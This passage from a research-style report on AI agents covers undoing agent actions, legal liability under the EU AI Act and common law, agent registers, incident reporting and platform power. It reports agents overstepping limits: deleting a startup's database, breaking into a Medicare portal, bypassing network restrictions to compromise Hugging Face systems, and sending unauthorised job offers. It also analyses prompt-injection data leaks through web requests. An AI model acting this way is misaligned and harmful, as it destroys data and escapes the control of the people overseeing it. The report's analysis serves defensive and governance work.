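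They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a rule based on the classes would have paused for approval. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action that carried it out. The rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every change but never for reading would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the class-based rule would have paused for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

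The difference arises because, once the agent has read any data, the software treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, since a web request can carry stolen data in its address. All 11 additional attacks depended on this. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the figure fell back to 18. The gain therefore comes mostly from guarding against leaks, and it provides little evidence about whether sorting actions by reversibility works better in general.

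The classes also didn't reduce the number of prompts. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Asking only about the most severe actions would have cut the approval points to 1,087, but it would have paused just 9 of the 29 attack actions. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the replay couldn't show what people would have answered or what the agent would have tried next.

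Human checking of the labels was weak. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 150 tools with an AI system's help and rated 148, approving the AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of them. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original label, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this isn't independent agreement. The mismatches still suggest that a tool's class is harder to determine than the scale implies, partly because it depends on who is using the tool and what else is connected.

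Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the page. In experiments, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind many web applications use.

### Later edits and messages already read

Rollback becomes risky once other people have made later changes. Suppose the agent changes a paragraph in the bakery's supplier contract, and an employee then corrects a delivery date further down. If the owner restores the copy saved before the agent's change, the employee's correction is lost too. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, and restoring the saved copy erased the later work every time.

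Two methods are safer. If someone has changed a file since the agent edited it, the software can leave the file as it is and let a person decide whether to restore it. Alternatively, the software can compare the original, the agent's version and the current one, and remove only the agent's changes. This *three-way merge* worked in all four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits affected the same line, the software correctly left the file alone.

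Reversing an agent's changes to a database can delete other people's work in a way that is hard to spot. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database exactly to its earlier state but also removes the colleague's row. A test that compares only the state before the agent acted with the state after the reversal would count this as a perfect recovery.

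Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface called TaskVM. Beside each live application, it lists what the agent should change, what must stay as it is and what the screen currently shows. If a colleague edits the document the agent is working on, the interface marks the conflict and prompts the user to settle it. It also labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, on the principle that restoring a checkpoint does not undo every action.

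In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and they trusted the agent more. Sessions with both interfaces replayed the same agent behaviour, so the outcomes were identical. The added trust is welcome if it comes from a better understanding of what can be undone, but it isn't evidence that people would recover more with TaskVM.

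Nobody can take back a message once someone has read it. The café's owner may have forwarded the apology to her accountant, who may have changed the books. Automatic processes also spread an action's effects. Setting the café's discount back to 5% doesn't change the four invoices that already went out at 15%. The bakery's owner would need a compensating action for each invoice, and might reasonably decide that recovering the money isn't worth a dispute with the café.

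### When a confirmation gets lost

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it asks the payment service to refund the café, and the service pays, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only an error. If it tries again, the café may be refunded twice and get $160.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can finish a job correctly after a fault, more than whether it can undo a mistake. In each trial, the agent does the same task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The main study had 2,880 of these pairs of runs, based on 12 tasks such as renewing a subscription or wiring money.

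Without faults, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials. When the trials they had passed were repeated with a fault, they succeeded in 46.7%, pooled across three recovery methods. When the software simply retried after an error, it caused a duplicate effect, such as a second payment, in 53.3% of all 960 trials of that method. The last two figures cover different sets of trials and add up to 100% only by coincidence.

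The main study used two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which few companies would trust with payments. Better models didn't solve the problem, because a model can't tell from an error message whether a payment went through. In trials without faults, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded 79.2% of the time. With plain retrying, they recovered from faults in only 21.5% of the trials where they were competent at the task, and they caused duplicates in 58.4% of all trials.

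The services can fix most of this. A program can give each request an *idempotency key*, a code that lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. Only three of the 12 tasks originally involved a service that supported such keys. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, the two newer models recovered in 97.2% of competent trials and caused no duplicates. A small drawback of this design is that the keys come from the contents of the request, so if the owner wanted to send the café two identical refunds within one task, the service would pay only one.

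If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check the service's records before retrying. On four of the tasks, this raised the recovery rate from 43% to 75%. When the fault left a change half finished, plain retrying never worked, and checking first worked in only 26% of trials.

These results come from only twelve tasks in simulated services, so the exact percentages will not carry over to an office, but the mechanism will. An emergency stop can cut off a request halfway, leaving it unclear whether the request went through, just as a dropped connection does. A compensating action can also lose its confirmation, and retrying it might then bill the café twice for the mistaken refund. After a stop, someone should therefore compare the platform's log with each service's own records before repeating or reversing anything.

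### What collections of incidents can show

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause damage that somebody has to undo. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for company data and AI systems, so it benefits commercially from a long and alarming list. The count is evidence that such accidents happen repeatedly, but it can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. It may also be too low, since companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents.

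Coverage of PocketOS, one of the best-documented cases, shows how errors enter such lists. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls the token an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway token. Leib says Cursor is Railway's code editor, but another company makes it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-written summary, reports significant data loss but doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data.

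A count of permanent losses based on that entry would be one too high, and a study of leaked AWS keys based on Smith's article would examine the wrong company. To understand reversal, it is more useful to know who could restore the data, how long it took and what was still missing afterwards. A deployer can collect these details for its own systems before an accident by having the agent delete a test record through each connector and then trying to restore it.

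## Who answers for what the agent does

Reversing an agent's mistake usually leaves some loss, and someone has to bear it. After the PocketOS deletion, the customer and its hosting company each blamed the other's choices. An agent that deals with strangers can involve more than two parties, some of whom have no contract with each other.

Suppose a hotel in Dublin receives 140 applications for two reception jobs. Its personnel officer asks an integrated agent to choose ten people to interview, write to all the applicants and update the personnel system. The agent rejects a well-qualified woman because of a two-year gap in her work history, which she spent looking after a child. It emails another applicant a job offer at €2,900 a month, although the hotel only meant to interview him. The hotel's night porter has also applied, and the agent moves him to a reception job in the personnel system,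 which ends his night allowance.

### What each party could know, prevent and repair

| Party | Could know | Could prevent | Could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model treats career gaps, if it tested for this | The tendency itself, through training | Later versions, for every customer |
| Platform company | That the agent was ranking people and writing to strangers | Unreviewed offers and record changes, by pausing them | Stop the agent and hand over the log |
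| Connector maker | Which calls reached the personnel system, but not why | Changes to records under a permission meant for reading | Faults in the connector |
| Hotel | Its own criteria, pay scales and legal duties | The agent's access to personnel records, or its use in hiring at all | Reconsider the woman, settle the offer, repay the porter |
| Personnel officer | The instruction and the shortlist | Any rejection or email she checked first | Only what the hotel lets her change |
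| Applicant | The email she received | Nothing | Nothing, though she can complain |

The rejected woman bears the largest loss and could not have prevented it. None of the others had both the technical and the local knowledge. The model provider could have found the bias against career gaps but didn't know the hotel was hiring, and the hotel couldn't examine the model. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties.

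A merged platform involves fewer companies. If one company makes the model, the platform and the connector, the first three rows of the table all describe that company, and it can't blame a supplier for a fault in any of the three products. It also holds most of the evidence about its own conduct.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

Like a product-safety law, the European Union's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its heaviest demands apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its *intended purpose* falls within one of eight listed areas, which include employment. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent screening CVs or ranking candidates falls within the employment area however its provider describes it.

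The Act separates two roles that a single company often combines. A model provider supplies a general-purpose model, and a system provider supplies the finished product, here the agent platform. For a high-risk system, the system provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, ensure that the product logs events and is suitably accurate and secure, and write instructions for deployers. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. At the hotel, that would mean the personnel officer could find out why the woman ranked 87th, put her back on the list and halt the emails.

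The hotel, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend it if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If the system contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, the applicant can ask for a meaningful explanation of its role. The Act also requires some deployers, mostly public bodies and those using AI for credit scoring or insurance, to assess the effect on fundamental rights in advance. A private hotel that uses AI to hire doesn't have to do this.

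Model providers must give companies that build on their models the information those companies need to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that outside companies that make an agent's tools, such as connectors, are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so it relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate.

Providers of the most capable models can also sign a voluntary code of practice that requires them to assign responsibility within their own companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. They must also give the people in those jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code covers systemic risks,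 such as loss of control or help with cyberattacks, so it probably would not cover a bias against career gaps.

### Which of these rules apply now

The hotel has none of the high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

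| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists employment among the uses whose deadline moved to December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

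One rule already in force concerns the emails. Interactive AI systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Nannini and colleagues argue that the rule protects the people an agent writes to as well as the person who gives it instructions. That reading fits an agent that answers applicants' questions, but it is less clear that someone who receives a single rejection letter has "interacted" with the system. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on these transparency duties, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

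During the postponement, data protection law still covers applicants' CVs and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and equality law covers hiring. But until December 2027 the platform company has no duty under the AI Act to build the oversight tools that would help the hotel obey those laws.

### One agent, several risk classes

Classification by intended purpose suits a product that does one thing. An integrated agent can move between classes whenever someone types a new instruction:

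| Instruction to the hotel's agent | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Summarise the staff meeting | Not high-risk |
| Answer guests' questions by email | Not high-risk, but must disclose that it is AI |
| Rank the 140 applicants | High-risk |
| Assign shifts according to each worker's past performance | High-risk |
| Train new receptionists on the booking system | Unclear |

The last row adapts an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, who ask whether training staff at work makes an employer a vocational training institution under the Act. Such doubts are common. The paper cites a study in which experts couldn't firmly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

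The agent's model, permissions and settings are the same in every row, and the hotel installed nothing new before asking for a ranking. The personnel officer may not know that her request changed the system's legal status. The platform could detect the change, since her instruction passes through its software, but only if its maker built a check for it.

The Commission's draft guidelines on responsibility, published in May 2026, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other material shows that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises its agent for "all your office work" but prohibits its use for recruitment only in the terms of service would probably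 be the provider of a high-risk system.

Nannini and colleagues describe the two options this leaves for platform companies. A company can use both contracts and technical controls to exclude hiring, credit and health care, or it can build the whole platform to the strictest standard it can foresee. The first option makes the agent less useful, and the second makes summarising a meeting as expensive to certify as ranking job applicants. A middle course would be to require the agent to enter a separate hiring mode, with its own controls, before it can rank anyone, which would deliberately restore one of the boundaries removed when the tasks were combined.

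If the platform company has properly excluded recruitment and the hotel uses the agent for it anyway, the hotel may legally become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The amended Act then requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The hotel would then have to certify a system it didn't build, without the original provider's help. A small employer's realistic options are to use a product sold for recruitment or to keep the general agent out of hiring.

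### Where the two legal analyses disagree

*Regulating AI Agents* and *AI Agents Under EU Law* agree on most of the rules but disagree about who must ensure human oversight. Suppose the platform instructs the hotel to have a person review every rejection, and the hotel never does. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to build or specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out the measures providers specify. They read the deployer's monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspension if a risk appears. Nannini and colleagues hold that the Act requires oversight to be effective during use, not just provided for in the design. In their view, a provider needs continuous records of who reviewed which action and what they decided.

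The wording of the Act supports Gardhouse and colleagues on the narrow point. The article on oversight sets design requirements for providers, and a provider can't force the hotel's officer to read anything. But deployers must follow the instructions for use, and an instruction as simple as "review every rejection" seems easy to enforce, even if a complicated oversight procedure would not be. Providers can avoid the question by making the platform hold each rejection until someone has opened the application, so oversight doesn't depend on the hotel reading the instructions.

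They also differ on what follows if an agent is too fast or too changeable to oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues see this mainly as a fault in the law, which assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse it, and they want lawmakers to change course. Nannini and colleagues mainly fault the product. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace doesn't meet the Act's requirements and so can't lawfully go on sale. They wrote in April 2026, before the postponement, so their conclusion won't apply to hiring agents until December 2027. It could then push companies to build agents that people can oversee.

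Either way, the personnel officer is in a weak position. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. An officer who has one afternoon to check 130 rejections could well become one.

### Agency, contract and negligence

The AI Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue when someone breaches it. The rejected woman can complain to a public authority, but she has to rely on other law for compensation. Three older bodies of law matter most here, and they are outlined below as they apply in common-law countries such as Ireland.

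*Agency law* covers people who act for others (their principals). Courts can treat an AI agent's acts as the hotel's own, even though the AI isn't an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person and can't owe duties or pay damages. A principal is often bound when it leads outsiders to believe that someone has authority to act for it, even if it privately forbade the act. By analogy, the hotel let the AI agent write from the hotel's official address about its job vacancy, so an applicant could reasonably believe that the offer came from the hotel.

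The test in *Contract law* is then what a reasonable recipient would have understood. An offer of €2,900 a month for a receptionist looks genuine, so if the man accepted it, the hotel would have trouble arguing that its software had made a mistake. If the email had said €29,000 a month, he should have realised that something was wrong, and the hotel could probably get out of the contract.

*Negligence* requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure. The closest decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount after travelling, which contradicted another page on the website. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested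 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information, whereas the hotel's agent made an offer and changed a record. But the argument that failed in that case would also fail for an agent, because it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers and not for actions the same software takes that affect them.

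*Moffatt* left open whether the company that supplied the software could also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about hiring software, the plaintiff sued the supplier. Derek Mobley said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time, and he alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the claim against Workday proceed. Employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting or advancing candidates to Workday's tools, which could make the company their agent under anti-discrimination law. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated, but the reasoning would apply easily to a platform whose AI agent sends the rejections itself.

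European product liability law will help less than it may appear to. A revised directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness. It might cover an agent that wiped someone's family photographs. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an investment agent that relies on stale data and loses a client money, but that example is doubtful because the directive's preamble excludes liability for purely economic losses. The preamble also excludes discrimination, so the woman who lost a chance at a job would have to use equality law.

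### Three ways to divide the bill

Making the **deployer** liable is simplest for the person harmed. The rejected woman knows which hotel she applied to but may never learn whose model it used. The hotel also chose to use an agent for hiring, benefits from the saved work and can restrict the agent's access. *Moffatt* takes this approach, and so do European data regulators. Spain's regulator confirmed in February 2026 that the organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how it uses people's data stays legally responsible, even when the agent acts autonomously.

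But the hotel can't retrain the model. If the bias against career gaps affects thousands of employers, each would pay for its own cases, while the provider, the only company able to remove the bias, would pay nothing. The hotel could in theory recover its costs from the provider, but a small customer has to accept the provider's standard terms, which usually limit such claims.

Making the provider liable puts pressure on the company that can fix the fault for everyone. Suppose an unreviewed hiring round has a 5% chance of causing a wrongful rejection that costs €6,000, so the expected loss is €300. If the hotel reviewed all 130 rejections at two minutes each, the work would take a little over four hours and cost about €130 at €30 an hour. If the provider could remove the bias by spending €1 million on testing and retraining, that would cost €20 a round over 50,000 hiring rounds. Both precautions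 cost less than the expected loss, but the provider's is far cheaper. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic for faults that come from the model.

The SAFE AI Act, proposed in the United States, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released it as a discussion draft. It was not law as of 4 December 2026. Such a rule fits the night porter's case better than the rejected woman's, because nobody asked the agent to change the porter's job, while the hotel did ask it to reject people.

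Provider liability is unfair when the deployer causes the problem. The platform company didn't give the agent write access to personnel records or decide to skip the review. If it had to pay anyway, careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices, and the company might withdraw useful functions from everyone. Suing a provider can also be hopeless if it is abroad or has no money.

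**Sharing liability by degree of control** follows the table of parties most closely. The provider would pay for harm caused by the model's bias, and the hotel for harm caused by the agent's access and the missing review. A provider's share could grow with the number of decisions it makes for its customers. If the provider switched on automatic updates to personnel records by default and the hotel never noticed, the provider would be responsible for much of the porter's loss.

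But someone has to prove who controlled what, and the applicant is least able to. The provider or the hotel holds the log, and each has a reason to blame the other. Even if she proves that someone wronged her, she could spend years finding out who did.

The solution is to separate her claim from the question of how the hotel and the provider split the cost. The hotel would pay her in full, then recover the provider's share from the provider. Another American proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would do part of this. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the Act, a deployer may have to take on the liability of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek to recover the share of the cost that corresponds to the developer's fault. The Act would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

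This combination seems the best option for an integrated agent, provided the hotel can get the log it needs to make its own claim. The hotel still bears the risk that the provider never pays. Insurance may not cover that risk, because traditional insurers have been withdrawing from AI through broad exclusions, as Nannini and colleagues note.

### What official guidance asks for

Several governments have published advice on agents, most of it voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and access before they deploy it. It also recommends that they make particular people responsible for the agent, set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. The hotel should have followed this advice,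 but it can't be fined for ignoring the framework.

The joint guidance that national cyber agencies issued in 2026 is also only advice. NIST, the American standards institute, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on agent security, including prompt injection and agent identities, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Neither step imposes a duty. Voluntary standards can still have legal effect if a customer writes them into a contract or a court uses them to judge whether someone took reasonable care.

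The Spanish data regulator's 71-page guidance comes closest to being binding, because it interprets a law that the regulator enforces. It tells organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for different users and purposes, limit how long they retain it and make it possible to erase. It also adopts a version of Meta's Rule of Two, which the hotel's agent broke by reading strangers' CVs, opening the personnel system and sending the rejections, all without human oversight. Breaching the guidance isn't automatically unlawful, but an Irish hotel would be unwise to ignore it, since the same data protection law applies in Ireland.

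### A register of agents

All of these approaches assume that organisations know which agents they run and who is in charge of them, but many apparently don't. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, so the figures are rough at best.

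Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register to address this. They observe that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who had the purpose has moved on. Each agent would therefore need an entry with four items. For the hotel, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of personnel |
| Purpose, in one line | Propose ten candidates for the two reception jobs |
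| Permissions | Read the applications folder and draft emails |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027 |

The owner has to write down the agent's purpose, and the agent gets only the permissions that purpose needs. The agent stops on its expiry date unless someone renews it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited authority in writing and lets the giver revoke it.

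This entry would have prevented two of the three mistakes. Without permission to send email or change records, the agent could not have made the offer or moved the porter. The entry wouldn't have removed the bias against career gaps, but it would have limited the agent to proposing the rejection. The one-line purpose would also have shown anyone who checked the register that the hotel was using a general agent for hiring, and the AI Act's classification depends on that use.

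A merged agent makes it harder to keep the register meaningful. If the hotel has one agent for everything, a single entry would have to read "help with office work", which justifies every permission and never expires. The register would need an entry for each standing task, and the platform would have to enforce each entry's permissions and expiry date separately. Otherwise, listing the tasks separately would not restrict what the agent can do.

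Naming an owner can also become a way to choose who takes the blame. The owner needs the authority to stop the agent and enough time to check its work. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record only makes someone answerable, and that accountability also requires consequences, such as a correction or a sanction. Their proposal borrows from well-tried arrangements elsewhere, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works for agents.

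### Late notice and the Medicare breach

People affected by an agent's actions can't limit the damage until they know what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

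Both judgments can be right. For about three months the government had no reason to check what the agent had reached, close the way in or decide whether to warn anyone. The government was lucky that the effects were minor, because it could have done nothing in that time if they had been serious. Evidence can also be lost during a delay, because some records, such as OpenAI's compliance records for Codex, last only weeks.

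Late notice would hurt the hotel's applicants. If the platform company discovered the bias in January and told the hotel in April, both jobs would be gone. The hotel could apologise to the woman and perhaps pay her, but it could no longer interview her for the job.

Some delays happen because nobody recognises the incident at first. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during internal tests between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but OpenAI understood its significance only after an audit in July. A deadline that starts when a company understands an incident would have started two months late. It is safer to require an early warning when a company first suspects that its agent has entered someone else's system,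 and to let it correct the details later.

European law has several reporting duties, with different triggers:

- **AI Act:** providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the authorities if they can establish a causal link to the system or model. The duty for high-risk hiring systems starts in December 2027.
- **Data protection law:** an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.
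- **Cyber Resilience Act:** since 11 September 2026, makers of software products have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. An agent that runs purely as a web service may fall outside this law.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the causal link is hard to establish for agents, because harm can arise from the model, a tool and the deployer's settings together, and each party may hold only part of the evidence. Reports under the AI Act go to public authorities, not to the people harmed. An applicant rejected because of a faulty model might never learn of the fault, since the rules on notifying people of data breaches don't cover a biased ranking.

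The hotel could partly protect itself with a contract that requires the platform company to report any suspected fault to it directly and within a fixed time, and to preserve the relevant logs. An organisation that an agent breaks into may have no contract with the agent's provider and may not even know the agent exists, so only a legal duty to notify can reliably protect it.

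## The power of the company that runs the platform

Suppose the bakery's dough mixer breaks, and the owner asks her agent to buy a new one for under $900. The agent compares only the three shops it has connectors for. It picks one by criteria she can't inspect and signs in with a token the platform holds. It asks her to approve the payment only because the platform requires this by default. She made one decision herself, and the company that runs the platform made or shaped the rest.

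Liability rules affect the company that runs the platform only after something has gone wrong. Until then, the company's power depends on who can check its decisions and how easily customers can leave.

### Five powers

| Power | Who can check it | What leaving takes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting default permissions | Administrators, within the options the company offers | Setting up the same rules in another product |
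| Admitting connectors | The connected service, which can refuse, or a deployer with its own gateway | Little, if the new platform supports the same connector standard |
| Choosing which service completes a task | Almost nobody, unless the user names the service or compares offers | Nothing for a single purchase, since she can buy directly |
| Holding tokens and memory | The service that issued a token can cancel it, but outsiders can't fully inspect the memory | Cancelling every token, signing in again and losing some of what the agent has learned |
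| Changing or withdrawing the agent | Large customers, if their contracts fix a notice period | Having another agent ready in time |

The choice of service is the hardest of these to check. If the agent buys a good mixer for $850, the owner has no reason to suspect that another shop had the same one for $810. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that a platform company could steer its agent towards its own products, or towards sellers that buy advertising or share revenue with it. This is a forecast based on how existing platforms treat buyers and sellers, and the paper doesn't show that any current agent does it. A deployer could test for it by giving the agent two made-up offers and then swapping the shops' names. If the agent keeps choosing the same shop after the swap, the name is influencing the choice.

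Users notice when a company withdraws a product, but they can do little to stop it. OpenAI gave users of its Atlas browser a month's notice before closing it. A provider can also replace the model behind an agent overnight for every customer, and the agent may then behave differently on a task that has worked for a year.

### Thompson's argument about aggregation

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has a general theory of how such power arises. According to his *Aggregation Theory*, distributors once competed by securing exclusive suppliers. The internet then made it free to distribute digital goods and almost free to serve one more customer, so a company could win by offering users the best experience. Suppliers had to go where the users were and became interchangeable. Thompson calls such a company an aggregator.

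Thompson (2026), in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators" and says that providing them is the technology industry's biggest prize. He reasons that people open an app to get a job done, so if an agent does the job, they no longer need to see the app. His phone has 689 apps, up from 151 in 2013, and he rarely opens most of them.

In the mixer example, the shop still has the stock, the warehouse and the returns desk, but it loses the page where it shows the owner its offers and recommendations. It has to compete for the agent's choice instead. The page may also have protected the owner, for example by warning her that the mixer needs a special power supply. An agent may click past that warning without telling her.

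The argument seems sound about where the commercial incentive lies, but it is less clear how far it has come true, because Thompson uses agents heavily and most people don't. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, lists whether shoppers want agents at all as an open question.

### Agents that work only for the user

Kapoor and colleagues expect much the same concentration as Thompson does, but they want to prevent it. They distinguish *platform agents*, which a company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from *agent advocates*, which act only for the user. An advocate would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. They describe the two types as ends of a spectrum and argue for moving as far towards advocates as safety allows.

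Platform agents are the default because the large companies already have the users, the data about how people work and billions in AI investment to recover. The agent's memory then makes it hard for users to switch. An agent that has worked for a bakery for three years has stored which suppliers deliver late and how the owner likes to phrase a complaint, and a rival's agent would have to learn all this from scratch.

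The paper recommends three measures:

- **Public access to models and computing power.** An advocate built on a platform company's model works only as long as that company permits it.
- **Open standards.** These would include credentials that identify an agent, its tools and whoever answers for it. *Clearing houses* would secure deals between agents and monitor them for fraud and collusion.
- **Market regulation.** Regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents, or require them to provide an interface for authorised ones.

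Kapoor and colleagues take several objections seriously. Nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal. A company that builds advocates also needs to make a profit, and might later turn its advocates into platform agents. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and many people may prefer the convenience of a large company's agent.

An advocate would remove the conflict of interest from the choice of mixer, but it wouldn't protect the bakery from prompt injection, and a small provider may have fewer security engineers than OpenAI or Google. Customers who stay with a large platform could get part of the benefit through a contract that bans payment for placement, or at least requires the company to disclose it.

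### What still limits the agent company

Agent companies have limited power because they depend on other companies. On a phone, the operating system normally keeps apps separate, so an assistant can read only what the system or the other app makes available. App stores also restrict which kinds of app can exist, as Squishy Computer's *Aggregators aren't open-ended* points out. Competing models limit what a provider can charge and how badly it can treat its customers. Online services can refuse to deal with an agent, an objection Kapoor and colleagues anticipated.

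Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's terms. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

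These limits restrict OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which has its own mail service and phone operating system. The companies that impose the limits also have their own interests. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, which are legitimate security concerns. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is mainly a commercial grievance.

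### Amazon v. Perplexity

The same conflict had already reached the courts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for something from Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't allow this. Comet sent Amazon no signal that an agent was active, though such a signal would have let Amazon block it.

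The user had given permission, but Amazon had refused it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but the appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The hacking law applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. It ruled out the agent because the law applies to a person or a company, and the agent is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers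 with the agent's help.

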